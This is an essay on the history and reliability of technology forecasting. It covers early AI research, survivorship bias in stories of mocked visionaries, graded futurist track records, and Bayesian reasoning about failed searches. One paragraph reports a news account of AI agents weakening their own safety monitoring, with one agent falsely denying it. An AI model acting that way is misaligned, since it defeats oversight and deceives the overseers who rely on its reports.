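### Which 1950s ideas survived

We can separate ideas that were early from methods that were wrong by imagining the researchers of the 1950s with today's computers. Their chess programs would have played very well, since searching more moves ahead improves play. But their translation programs, which used dictionaries and grammatical rules, would have produced much the same bad translations, only faster. Shannon saw the problem in 1963, when he wrote that a first-rate translation program would need some primitive notion of what the words meant.

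Turing had calculated that sixty people, each writing about a thousand digits of program a day as he did, would need fifty years to write a billion. He therefore proposed starting with a simple "child" program and educating it, partly through rewards and punishments, instead of writing all the rules by hand. He thought it wise to include some randomness, and expected the teacher to have little idea what was going on inside the program. This describes current AI quite well. Developers start with a network of random numbers, train it on examples and then often train it further with rewards. They still understand only part of what happens inside it.

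The Dartmouth proposal also included neural networks. Minsky had written his doctoral thesis on them, but in 1969 he and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest kind could not do certain tasks, and most of the research money went elsewhere. Shannon had been more patient, and two of his predictions proved right. In 1961 he guessed that a machine good at recognising patterns would spread each function over many components, so that no single part had an easily described job. In 1963 he noted that the largest simulated networks had only a few thousand neurons, and said he expected no spectacular results for ten or twenty years unless neurophysiologists made a breakthrough.

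The Dartmouth proposal rested on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. Most early programs followed from this idea and were attempts to write down how people reason. Today's AI also needs a precise description, but of how a network should learn rather than of how to recognise a cat. The founders' goal was therefore early, and their main method was wrong for most of what they wanted machines to do. Many of them also believed that a program that played great chess would reveal the principles behind all intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected at the time that success on narrow tasks need not lead to general intelligence. Deep Blue, for example, could only play chess.

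Even with a modern computer, researchers in 1955 could not have made neural networks work, because they also lacked the algorithms and data. Training a network with several layers requires working out how much each connection contributed to a mistake. Backpropagation does this, but researchers did not widely adopt it until the 1980s. Networks also need examples to learn from. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion words and parts of words. At four characters each, that is about 240,000 times as much text as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which Turing put at 2 × 10⁹ bits. Nobody in the 1950s had anything like that much text in computer-readable form.

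Better algorithms have reduced the computing power that AI needs. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months since 2012. That is a factor of about 90,000 over eleven years, though the estimate is very uncertain. Epoch also found that growth in computing power had contributed even more to progress. This favours Moravec over McCarthy, who expected most of the progress to come from ideas. But the two causes are hard to separate, because researchers find many better algorithms by running experiments on large computers.

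### Past overprediction and present worries

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that past overpredictions of AI do not imply that AI is impossible or will never arrive. He thought progress had been slow mainly because the technical problems were harder than the pioneers foresaw, but that left open how hard the problems were and how much work remained. He also suggested that forecasters often choose twenty years because it is soon enough to attract attention, far enough away for several breakthroughs to happen first, and late enough that many forecasters will be near the end of their careers.

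Bostrom's logic is sound, but it would have been just as sound if AI had made no progress after 2014. In the 1970s Moravec had made a positive argument for feasibility by comparing animal brains with the birds that had shown flight to be possible. The record of failure is also shorter than people often suppose. Muehlhauser found that the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs for narrow commercial tasks, so its collapse is weak evidence about whether general intelligence is possible. Brooks drew the opposite lesson from the field's history in 2018, seven years before GPT-4.5 passed Turing's test. He argued that thousands of researchers had worked on human-level AI for 62 years without a sudden turning point.

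People also disagree about when to prepare for a technology that does not yet exist. In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, said that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. He meant that dangerous AI was too far off for anyone to do useful work on preventing it, not that it was impossible.

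Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, replied in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the comparison was false. Nobody was trying to move billions of people to Mars, but companies and governments were already spending heavily on making AI more capable. He thought this work was more like planning to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat when they arrived. He also argued that the right time to start preparing depends on how long the preparation takes as well as how far away the problem is. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 50 years, nobody would suggest waiting 45 years before acting.

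As of December 2026, nobody has been to Mars, but AI developers regularly deal with milder forms of the problem that Ng set aside. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) describes two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. Ng could fairly say that he had been talking about killer robots, which would be worse. But his argument depended on the problem being too distant to work on, and within eleven years developers could work on it.

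Russell's comparison has held up better, though developers now prepare more than his example of a plan without air or water suggests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Alignment means making AI systems act as people intend, and the methods for it are still imperfect.

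## Ideas that never arrived, and the record of long-range forecasts

Clarke collected many more examples of mistaken experts than Newcomb, Comte and Rutherford. *Quotes* (Arsov, 2025) reproduces some of the others from *Profiles of the Future*. In 1878 gas shares fell when Thomas Edison announced that he was working on an electric lamp for the home. The British Parliament set up a committee, whose expert witnesses said that practical men could ignore Edison. In 1956 the incoming Astronomer Royal, Richard Woolley, called space travel "utter bilge", and the Soviet Union launched Sputnik the next year.

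Clarke picked these cases because the experts were wrong. Few people write books about the ideas that experts were right to dismiss.

### What a list of visionaries leaves out

Suppose experts judged 1,000 new ideas over a century, mocking 800 and accepting 200. This table uses invented counts but real examples.

| | Succeeded | Failed | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mocked | 40 (Edison's lamp, Moon rockets) | 760 (perpetual motion, making rain with dynamite) | 5% |
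| Accepted | 120 (jet airliners) | 80 (nuclear-powered aircraft) | 60% |

If we count the failures too, the experts were right about 95 per cent of the ideas they mocked, and a mocked idea was one-twelfth as likely to succeed as an accepted one. Someone who collects stories of vindicated visionaries looks only at the 40 mocked ideas that succeeded. Because every idea in the collection worked, a reader may conclude that mockery is no reason for doubt, or even that it is a good sign.

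Suppose that only 10 mocked ideas had failed instead of 760. The success rate would be 40 out of 50, or 80 per cent, but the collection would contain the same 40 stories. A list of successes is compatible with almost any success rate, and a longer list does not help unless someone also counts the failures.

Survivorship bias can also affect which opinions people remember. The *Nature* reviewer who dismissed Cleator's book on rockets in 1936 is well known. But Arsov's extracts show that in 1924 a reviewer in the same journal declined to rule out that people would carry out the scheme in Oberth's book on rockets before the human race died out. Someone who wanted to show that experts are open-minded could quote that review instead.

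Nobody has filled in a table like this with real counts. Most failed proposals left no record, and it is unclear what would count as one idea. Edison's lamp could count as one success, or as one success and thousands of failures, one for each filament he tried and rejected.

### Some of the missing cases

Perpetual-motion machines would make up much of any list of ideas that were mocked and then failed. One popular design, which the French draughtsman Villard de Honnecourt drew in the thirteenth century, is a wheel with hinged weights around its rim. The weights swing outwards on the side going down, and their greater distance from the axle is meant to make them turn the wheel harder than the weights on the side going up. But the hinges also leave more weights on the rising side at any moment, which makes up for their shorter distance from the axle, so the wheel stops. The engineer Henry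 Dircks published two volumes of perpetual-motion schemes, in 1861 and 1870.

Alchemists were right that lead can be turned into gold, but their methods could not have worked. A lead nucleus has 82 protons and a gold nucleus has 79, so turning one into the other means removing three. The alchemists used furnaces and acids, but chemical reactions only rearrange the electrons around a nucleus. At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, lead nuclei that narrowly miss each other at nearly the speed of light sometimes lose three protons. Between 2015 and 2018 this produced about 86 billion gold nuclei, most of which broke up almost immediately. Together they weighed 29 trillionths of a gram and had no commercial value. An American startup has proposed making gold in quantity from mercury, but it would first need a working fusion power plant.

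Experts took nuclear-powered aircraft seriously. From 1946 the United States spent 15 years and about $1 billion trying to build a nuclear-powered bomber that could stay in the air for days. Engineers ran a jet engine on heat from a reactor on the ground. They also flew a bomber 47 times with a working reactor on board, though the reactor did not power the plane. The crew sat in a compartment lined with about 12 tons of lead and rubber. No law of physics ruled out a nuclear-powered bomber, but the shielding was heavy, a crash would have scattered radioactive material, and long-range missiles could reach the same targets. President Kennedy cancelled the programme in 1961.

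Concorde carried paying passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. Airlines had reserved more than 70, but only 14 entered service. Concorde burned roughly as much fuel crossing the Atlantic as a jumbo jet carrying about four times as many people, and its sonic boom kept it from flying faster than sound over land. In January 2025 the American company Boom flew a small supersonic test aircraft, so someone may yet revive supersonic passenger travel.

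Flying cars have been feasible for more than seventy years. The American engineer Moulton Taylor flew his Aerocar, a car with detachable wings, in 1949. The authorities certified it in 1956, but he built only six. Slovakia certified another, the AirCar, in 2022. A car needs to be heavy enough to survive a collision and an aeroplane needs to be light, so a vehicle that does both jobs tends to do neither well. Its driver also needs a pilot's licence and usually a runway. In 2025 Chinese regulators allowed EHang to sell flights in small electric aircraft with no pilot on board, but these cannot drive on roads. As of December 2026 flying cars are still a curiosity. They count as a failure if people expected most commuters to own one, but not if they expected only that someone would build one.

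Goddard was right about rockets. As a student in the first decade of the twentieth century, he also proposed a train that would run through an airless tube. Elon Musk revived a version of the idea in 2013 under the name Hyperloop. Brooks reports in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that every company formed to commercialise it has since shut down. Both of Goddard's ideas were premature, but accounts of his foresight usually mention only the one that succeeded.

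These cases are hard to sort into successes and failures. Concorde worked but lost money, transmutation works but is useless, and the Hyperloop might still work if someone funded the tube. Fusion power and molecular manufacturing (building products atom by atom) remain undecided. To calculate a base rate, a forecaster must first decide which of these outcomes count as success.

### Clarke's own forecasts

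Clarke attached dates to so many of his predictions that his record is a useful check on his optimism. In the introduction that Arsov reproduces, he looks back at a novel he wrote in 1947. In it, he correctly predicted that a rocket would first hit the Moon in 1959. He put the first crewed satellites in 1970 and the first people on the Moon in 1978, but both came nine years earlier.

Once spaceflight had begun, he made the opposite mistake. The Space Review's *The perils of spaceflight prediction* describes a BBC interview from 1963 in which he said that people would fly around the Moon "possibly in five years, certainly in ten". Apollo 8 did so in December 1968. He also expected people to land on Mars in 25 years. He kept having to move that date:

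| Year of forecast | Date for the first Mars landing | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 1988 | 25 |
| 1971 | 1994 | 23 |
| 2001 | 2021 | 20 |

Open Culture's *Arthur C. Clarke Predicts in 2001 What the World Will Look By* (2015) quotes a piece in which Clarke recalled the 1971 forecast. The Space Review attributes the 1963 error to extrapolation. Progress in the early 1960s had been faster than even the enthusiasts expected, and Clarke assumed that it would continue. But the space race funded that progress, which slowed when the United States had other uses for the money. A chart he drew up in 1958 has the same fault. According to The Engineer's *We are on a road to somewhere*, the chart predicted fusion power by 1990 and colonies on other planets by 2000, although it also predicted a global library by 2005, which is a fair description of the internet.

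In November 2001 Clarke gave an audience in Massachusetts a timeline for the next century, which Kurzweil (2001), in *Arthur C. Clarke Offers His Vision of the Future*, lists in full. Fifteen of the entries have dates from 2002 to 2020, and twelve of them plainly did not happen on time:

- a clean new energy source, possibly cold fusion (2002)
- a five-year deadline for the car industry to replace fossil fuels (2003)
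- the first publicly admitted human clone (2004)
- the closing of the last coal mine (2006)
- the destruction of a city by an atomic bomb, and then of all nuclear weapons (both 2009)
- a new form of energy from space (2010)
- Prince Harry's flight into space (2013)
- complete control of matter at the atomic level (2015)
- the replacement of all currencies by one based on the megawatt-hour (2016)
- Clarke's hundredth birthday in orbit (2017; he died in 2008)
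- artificial intelligence at human level (2020)

The other three are arguable. Cameras spread, but it is doubtful that they eliminated "many forms of criminal activity" by 2010. Clarke predicted space flights for the public in 2011, and by then a few very rich people had bought seats on Russian rockets. The last entry, a meteorite impact in 2019, is true of every year, since small meteorites fall constantly. But in the version that Open Culture summarises, the meteor causes tsunamis that wreck the coasts of Greenland and Canada, which did not happen. Clarke therefore scores between zero and three out of fifteen, and he does better where his wording is vaguer.

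The entries about the prince and the birthday suggest that Clarke was partly amusing himself. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for his own bold predictions, was on the panel that evening. He thought Clarke's dates for energy advances were at least a decade too early but praised his forecasts about intelligent machines and nanotechnology.

### Grading the futurists

Two reviews published in 2022 tried to measure how well well-known futurists had done, and they came to quite different conclusions.

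The programmer Dan Luu started with Wikipedia's list of notable futurists to avoid choosing people whose record he already knew. He took predictions whose dates had passed and graded each one as worded. He counted near misses as misses and did not grade statements that something "may" happen, since they cannot be false. Several futurists were too vague to score. He then added some people he remembered as good forecasters, and he admits this part of the sample is biased.

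*The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* examines a different group, the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, chose them because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction, and because they were famous for their stories and not for being right. He asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade their predictions. Arb collected about a third of their non-fiction and ignored the fiction. It marked each prediction as right, wrong or ambiguous and rated its difficulty from 1 to 5. Karnofsky's totals cover predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead.

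| Forecaster | Grader | Predictions | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | Luu | 59 from a list on Wikipedia | 7% |
| Michio Kaku, physicist | Luu | those in roughly the first half of a 1997 book | 3% |
| Patrick Dixon, business writer | Luu | those in a 1998 book | 10% |
| Steve Yegge, programmer | Luu | 9, made in 2004 | 50% |
| Isaac Asimov | Arb Research | 52 | 44% |
| Arthur C. Clarke | Arb Research | 277 | 47% |
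| Robert Heinlein | Arb Research | 60 | 32% |

An admirer of Kurzweil's had put his accuracy at 86 per cent, citing the same Wikipedia list on which Luu gave him 7.

Arb's percentages leave out ambiguous cases and near misses. If all of those count as wrong, Asimov's score falls to 35 per cent, Clarke's to 40 and Heinlein's to 28. All three still score far above Kurzweil, Kaku and Dixon, so strictness about near misses explains only a small part of the gap.

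The graders also disagreed about what counts as a prediction. Luu found that Arb had marked a passage from one of the writers as "unambiguously right", although it consists mostly of questions about whether computers would make sport less interesting. Arb gave the same mark to a statement that computers "may well" foster human creativity. Luu would have graded neither. A reader replying to *dan luu on futurist predictions*, a forum post about the review, at first found it odd that Luu criticised futurists for being too certain but threw out the predictions that expressed doubt. The reader then accepted that a bare "may" is useless for judging a track record. A forecaster who is unsure can state a probability, which can be graded, but none of these futurists did.

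Kurzweil is the only futurist whom both reviews discuss, and here the disagreement is about arithmetic. Volunteers had rated 105 of his predictions for 2019 on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false). Karnofsky relied on a summary that added up all the individual ratings. Luu objected that this total means little, because the volunteers skipped whichever questions they liked. He averaged the ratings for each prediction and found only three that rounded to "true". The author of *dan luu on futurist predictions* removed the volunteers who had left large gaps and tried several rules:

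| Rule for calling a prediction true | Number out of 105 |
|---|---|
| Average rating below 1.5 | 3 |
| Middle rating (median) is 1 | 6 |
| Average rating below 2 | 8 |
| Most common rating is 1 | 14 |

Kurzweil's score can therefore range from 3 to 13 per cent on the same ratings. For a prediction about how widely people would use cochlear implants, the most common rating was "true" but the average was about 2.5, probably because the volunteers understood "widely used" differently.

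The largest problem in comparing forecasters' records is that some predictions are much harder than others. According to Luu, the economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his settled bets, mainly by betting against people who expected something dramatic. An example of a dramatic prediction is Kurzweil's claim in 2001 that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. Caplan's approach is excellent for winning bets, but it would never have identified the Moon landing in advance. Arb's ratings of difficulty help a little. On the hardest predictions, Asimov got 10 right and 11 wrong, Clarke got 14 right and 10 wrong, and Heinlein got 1 right and 16 wrong. Asimov's and Clarke's scores are impressive if the ratings are fair, but the graders judged difficulty decades later, when they knew what had happened.

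Karnofsky believed that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and he asked whether past futurists' record was a reason to ignore such claims. He concluded that it was not, since even novelists' casual guesses had often come true, and he expected careful research to do better. Luu replied that Karnofsky had repeatedly rounded up in favour of his own view, and that attaching probabilities to a guess does not make it well informed. Karnofsky's conclusion is reasonable if it means only that long-range forecasting is not hopeless. But novelists' overall success rate, across subjects as different as telephones and Mars, is weak evidence about any particular forecast.

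Luu's explanation of the failures is more useful than his percentages. The worst forecasters applied one big idea, usually exponential growth, to subjects they knew only superficially. Dixon saw that telephone lines were getting cheaper and concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005. The better forecasters knew their field in detail and reviewed their mistakes. Luu includes Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s in this group because of their internal memos about the internet. But he picked them because he remembered them as right, so the comparison needs testing on people chosen before their accuracy is known.

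### Right about whether, wrong about when

A dated prediction can be wrong about what will happen or only about when, but graders usually give it a single mark. Kurzweil expected telephones to translate conversations in the early 2000s. Luu marked this wrong, adding that the technology still worked poorly in 2022. In January 2024 Samsung started selling a phone that translates calls as people speak, so Kurzweil's idea was feasible, but he was about two decades too early. Low scores on dated predictions are therefore good evidence that futurists are bad at dates, but much weaker evidence that their ideas are impossible.

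Clarke tried to avoid the problem in *Profiles of the Future* by saying that he was concerned "with what, not with when". That is a sensible way to explore what is possible, but a prediction without a deadline can never be proved wrong. Forecasts that something is impossible are also hard to test when their time limit is vague. Vannevar Bush, who had led American wartime science, told the Senate in December 1945 that a 3,000-mile rocket was impossible "for many years". Clarke counted this as a blunder, but a Soviet rocket first flew farther than that in August 1957, so whether Bush was wrong depends on whether nearly twelve years counts as "many".

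Forecasts can also leave unclear which event their date refers to. According to Brooks, getting a research idea working in a laboratory usually takes ten to twenty years, deploying a finished product widely often takes another twenty or more, and changing the whole economy takes over fifty. In 1987 he heard a talk about a self-driving car on a motorway near Munich. Nearly forty years later, Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 driverless vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny share of the city's cars. Someone who had predicted self-driving cars for 1990 could claim to have been early, late or exactly right, depending on which stage they said they meant.

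The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *Timing Technology* that people are often good at predicting what will happen but nearly always bad at predicting when. His main evidence is Stewart Brand's 1988 book about the MIT Media Lab. Gwern found that much of what the Lab's researchers expected, such as fast home internet connections and powerful pocket computers, had become ordinary. But hardly anyone in the book got rich from it, and people who started a few years later usually made the money.

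Virtual reality is one of his cases. People imagined it in the 1950s, and companies and governments spent heavily on it in the 1980s and 1990s. Jaron Lanier, who led one of the early companies, says sensors, displays and batteries cost too much. No virtual reality laboratory could have lowered those costs, because the parts became cheap only when manufacturers made them by the billion for smartphones. Palmer Luckey, who founded the headset company Oculus, says anyone could have built his device for about $500 by mid-2008, but nobody was paying attention. Facebook bought Oculus in 2014 for $2.3 billion.

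Videophones had a similar history. AT&T showed one at the New York World's Fair in 1964 and offered a service in Pittsburgh in 1970 for $160 a month, but hardly anyone subscribed. For decades people wrongly blamed a lack of demand, saying that nobody wants to be seen while talking on the telephone. Gwern watched his aunt make a video call on her iPhone in 2012 and concluded that the early machines had not been good enough. They were also expensive, and a videophone is useless until one's friends have one too.

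People who are right about a technology can still be ruined by acting on it too soon. Suppose a founder is certain that a product will become practical within the next 20 years, with every year equally likely, and has enough money for three years. The chance that it becomes practical in time is 3 in 20, or 15 per cent, so the founder has an 85 per cent chance of failing despite being right about the technology. Waiting is also expensive for an investor who has enough money to do it. At 7 per cent a year, an ordinary investment of $1 million grows to about $3.9 million in 20 years, so the early bet has to return nearly four times the stake to match it.

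Gwern thinks waiting does not solve the founder's problem, because other people keep trying and one of them will happen to start at the right moment. It is also hard to invest in an idea without choosing a company. The United States had 272 car companies in 1909, and only three came to dominate the industry, two of which later went bankrupt. An investor who knew that cars would take over but bought a company at random had about a 1 per cent chance of choosing one of those three. Gwern thinks society benefits from all these attempts because one eventually succeeds, even though most of the people who make them lose.

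His argument about timing is persuasive, but his claim that forecasters are usually right about the outcome rests on selected cases. He warns that people forget failed companies and think the successes were inevitable. Yet nearly all his examples are failures whose ideas later worked, such as selling pet food online. Choosing such examples leaves out ideas that never worked, just as Potter's list of inventions leaves out whatever nobody has invented yet. He also did not count the Media Lab's hits and misses. The Lab worked on holographic displays in the 1980s, and homes still do not have them. Even virtual reality is a doubtful success, since Brooks lists the metaverse, the shared virtual world that was supposed to follow from it, among the fashions that have almost disappeared.

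Gwern's admiration for the Media Lab can be reconciled with Luu's low scores for futurists. The Lab's researchers were building the things they predicted, like the Microsoft executives Luu praised, and Gwern did not penalize them for being ten years off. The futurists Luu scored mostly wrote about other people's work and gave dates.

### Does every possible technology arrive in the end?

Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, set out in "The Future of Humanity" (2009), holds that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops. If this is correct, the only open questions about an important idea are whether it is feasible and how long it will take to arrive.

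The conjecture concerns capabilities, not particular machines, so nuclear aircraft are not a counterexample, even though they were almost certainly feasible and nobody finished one. The US Air Force wanted to be able to strike targets on the other side of the world, and it got that ability from missiles and from bombers that refuel in the air. Concorde is not a counterexample either. It let people cross the Atlantic in three and a half hours, and the conjecture does not rule out their having since lost that ability. The same is true of landing on the Moon, which astronauts last did in 1972. Clarke wrote in 1999 that he had never expected people to get there and then abandon it.

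Human cloning is a harder case. Chinese researchers cloned monkeys in 2018 by a method similar to the one that produced Dolly the sheep, so cloning a person is probably feasible. Many countries forbid it, and 22 years after the date on Clarke's timeline nobody has publicly demonstrated it. A supporter of the conjecture can reply that someone eventually will, that scientists already have the basic capability and choose not to use it, or that cloning people is not important. Any of these replies might be true, but together they make it difficult to see what could refute the conjecture.

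There are still good reasons to take it seriously. Many countries and companies do research, so one can continue work that another abandons, and a useful capability stays useful for centuries while the cost of getting it tends to fall. These reasons are strongest for things many people want and a small group could build. They are weaker for a project like the Hyperloop, which needs a great deal of money and land before anyone can use it, and weaker still where most governments agree on a ban.

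Like Clarke's interest in "what, not when", the conjecture gives forecasters no date. But in the introduction to *Profiles of the Future*, Clarke wrote that, at the rate of progress in 1962, he could not imagine any feat that would take more than a hundred years if it could be done at all. The hundred years end in 2062, but checking his claim then will require knowing which of the feats not yet achieved are possible.

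## How far failure so far should lower the odds

In 1865 nobody had travelled to the Moon or built a perpetual-motion machine, but only the failure to build the machine was good evidence of impossibility. Nobody had the engines, the liquid oxygen or the money to reach the Moon, so there would have been no travellers by 1865 even if the trip was feasible. Their absence was almost as likely if Moon travel was feasible as if it was impossible, so it gave people almost no help in deciding which was true.

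We can calculate exactly how much a failure should lower the odds. Suppose engineers propose 100 machines, of which 50 are feasible, and after some years they have built 5. Of the 95 unbuilt machines, 45 are feasible, so the chance that any one of them is feasible has fallen from 50 per cent to 45/95, or 47 per cent. If the engineers had built 45, only 5 of the 55 unbuilt machines would be feasible, or 9 per cent.

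The general formula is:

probability that an idea is feasible, given no success yet = pS / (pS + 1 − p)

- p is the prior, meaning the probability that the idea is feasible, judged before taking the failure into account.
- S is the probability that nobody would have succeeded yet if the idea is feasible.
- 1 − p is the prior probability that the idea is infeasible. It has no multiplier because an infeasible idea is certain not to have succeeded.

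The likelihood ratio is 1/S, since failure has a probability of 1 if the idea is infeasible and S if it is feasible.

| Chance of no success yet if feasible (S) | Likelihood ratio | Belief that started at 80% | Belief that started at 50% | Belief that started at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.01 | 79.8% | 49.7% | 9.9% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 78% | 47% | 9% |
| 50% | 2 | 67% | 33% | 5% |
| 10% | 10 | 29% | 9% | 1% |

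A premature idea belongs in the top row. Failure so far hardly lowers its odds, so the forecast depends almost entirely on the prior, which a forecaster has to get from physics, an existence proof or a base rate.

Perpetual-motion wheels belong below the bottom row. In the thirteenth century, inventors already had the wheels, weights and hinges they needed. Suppose that some arrangement of these parts could run for ever, and that each of 500 inventors had a 1 per cent chance of finding it. The chance that all 500 would miss it is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 per cent, so their failure would lower a 50 per cent belief that such an arrangement exists to below 1 per cent. The conservation of energy is a much better reason to reject the wheels, but someone who did not know of it could still have learned a good deal from the failures.

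S cannot be greater than 1, so failure can never make an idea more likely to be feasible. People who list great inventions once thought impossible sometimes write as if it could.

### Impossible or just hard

"Feasible" covers both easy and difficult ideas, and failure counts much more heavily against the easy ones. In this invented example, a forecaster starts with three possibilities:

| | Belief before | Chance of no success yet | Belief after |
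|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible and easy | 40% | 10% | 7% |
| Feasible but hard | 40% | 90% | 60% |
| Impossible | 20% | 100% | 33% |

The forecaster's belief that the idea is feasible falls only from 80 to 67 per cent, but the belief that it is easy almost disappears. The AI researchers of the 1950s who expected success within ten or twenty years held the view in the first row. Muehlhauser found that by 1977 John McCarthy was saying it would take between five and 500 years, so he had much less to revise.

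### Seven empty drawers

A puzzle about a lost letter makes the arithmetic easier to see. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) gave students a version of it in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*. An assistant puts letters in a desk 80 per cent of the time and somewhere else 20 per cent of the time. The desk has eight drawers, and a letter in the desk is equally likely to be in any of them. Someone opens the drawers one by one and finds nothing.

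| Empty drawers so far | Chance that the letter is in the desk | Chance that it is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

After seven empty drawers, S is 1/8, because a letter in the desk would have a one in eight chance of being in the last drawer. The formula gives (0.8 × 1/8) / (0.8 × 1/8 + 0.2) = 0.1/0.3, or 33 per cent.

Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes* gets the same answers more simply by treating "somewhere else" as two extra drawers that nobody can open, making ten equally likely places. After n empty drawers, 10 − n places are left, and 8 − n of them are in the desk. The letter is therefore in the desk with probability (8 − n)/(10 − n) and in the next drawer with probability 1/(10 − n).

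With each empty drawer, the searcher should grow less confident that the letter is in the desk but more confident that it is in the next drawer. If a 10 per cent chance made the first drawer worth opening, the eighth is worth opening at 33 per cent. Benkert and Letina (2024) reach a similar result for research in *Never-ending Search for Innovation*. In their model, a researcher chooses among several projects, at most one of which can succeed. They prove that if the search is worth starting, it is best to continue until a project succeeds, even though none may. An inventor's persistence can therefore be rational and still be poor evidence that the invention is feasible.

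Most people find the puzzle hard. Of the 61 students in the first experiment, only 12 saw that each empty drawer lowers the chance for the whole desk but raises the chance for each unopened drawer, and none gave a fully correct set of numbers. Two mistakes accounted for about two-thirds of the answers. Some students kept the chance for the whole desk at 80 per cent however many drawers were empty. Others kept the chance for each drawer at 10 per cent. They therefore took ten points off the desk for every empty drawer and ended at 10 per cent instead of 33. Technology enthusiasts often make the first mistake by treating failures as irrelevant, and sceptics often make the second by lowering the odds too much after each one.

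In later surveys, Falk and colleagues drew a desk with ten drawers, two of which the searcher could not open. A third of the students in one survey and more than half in another then got the numbers right, but none of them managed to apply the method to a similar problem about waiting for a bus.

*Hope function*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that many forecasting problems have the same structure. For an invention, the desk represents the possibility that it can be done, and each drawer represents a way of doing it. But inventors do not know how many drawers there are. If there were 1,000 instead of eight, finding seven empty would only lower the chance that the invention is possible from 80 to 79.9 per cent.

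Inventors also repeat one another's failures without knowing it, like a searcher who forgets which drawers he has opened. If he picks one of the eight drawers at random each time, seven failures leave a 61 per cent chance that the letter is in the desk, compared with 33 per cent if he never repeats a drawer. His chance of finding it on the next attempt also falls, from 10 per cent at the start to under 8 per cent. A thousand inventors who all try the same hinged wheel have learned less about machines in general than their number suggests.

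### Drawers that would not open

Now suppose that five of the seven drawers were locked. The searcher pulled each handle, could not open the drawer and counted it as empty. He has really searched only two drawers, so S is 6/8, and the chance that the letter is in the desk is

(0.8 × 0.75) / (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2) = 75 per cent.

If all seven had been locked, S would be 1 and the chance would still be 80 per cent, because the searcher would have found nothing in them whether or not the letter was there.

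Failed attempts made before an enabling technology exists should not lower the odds that the goal is possible. Henson's steam aeroplane of the 1840s would have failed whether or not flight was feasible, because its engine was too heavy. Its failure was therefore not evidence against flight, though it was good evidence about steam engines.

The search for Air France Flight 447 shows how serious this mistake can be. The airliner crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. Two ships spent 31 days listening for the beacons on its flight recorders and heard nothing. Other searches failed too, and in 2010 the French investigators asked a group of statisticians to work out where the wreck was most likely to be. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) explains that the statisticians multiplied the probability that the wreck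 was in each place by the chance that the searchers would have missed it there, then rescaled the results to add up to 100 per cent. This is the same formula, applied to many places instead of two possibilities.

They estimated that a ship passing within about 1.7 km had a 77 per cent chance of hearing at least one beacon, after allowing for damage in the crash, so they multiplied the probability of each place near the ships' tracks by 0.23. A place that started at 50 per cent would fall to 19 per cent once all the probabilities were rescaled to add up to 100. But the beacons had probably never worked. When investigators later connected a recovered one to a full battery, it made no sound. The wreck was in an area that the ships had covered thoroughly.

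The statisticians doubted that the beacons had worked, so they drew a second map that ignored the listening search. The wreck was in one of the most likely areas on that map. A new search began near the centre of the circle around the plane's last known position and found the wreck within a week, in April 2011.

By their description, the first map also multiplied a place's weight by 0.23 for every track that passed within range. A place near two tracks would therefore have lost about 95 per cent of its weight, even though a dead beacon is silent on every pass. Stone and colleagues later wrote that they should have calculated the probabilities of the beacons' failure and the wreck's position jointly. Similarly, if 100 people fail at an invention because they all lack the same engine, their failures amount to one piece of evidence.

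### Laplace's rule

The formula needs a value for S, and for most technologies nobody knows how likely success was in any given year. Pierre-Simon Laplace, a French mathematician, proposed a way to manage without knowing. He asked how likely the Sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that each day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise and that every value of this chance, from 0 to 1, is equally likely beforehand. After s successes in n trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is

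(s + 1) / (n + 2).

Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record gives the same fraction. Laplace added that anyone who understands what causes day and night can be far more certain of the sunrise than the rule implies.

When there have been no successes, the rule gives 1/(n + 2). Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Counting from the Dartmouth meeting of 1956, he had 64 years of failure by 2020, so the chance of success in the next year was 1/66. The chance of failing for 16 more years was

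65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 80 per cent,

which left a 20 per cent chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

Davidson did not believe this figure. Laplace's rule gives any project an even chance of success in its first year, and a 91 per cent chance within ten years. Hardly anyone who knows about ambitious research would accept that. The result also depends on the length of each trial. If a trial lasts a month instead of a year, the chance of success within ten years rises to 99 per cent, and if it lasts two years, the chance falls to 83 per cent.

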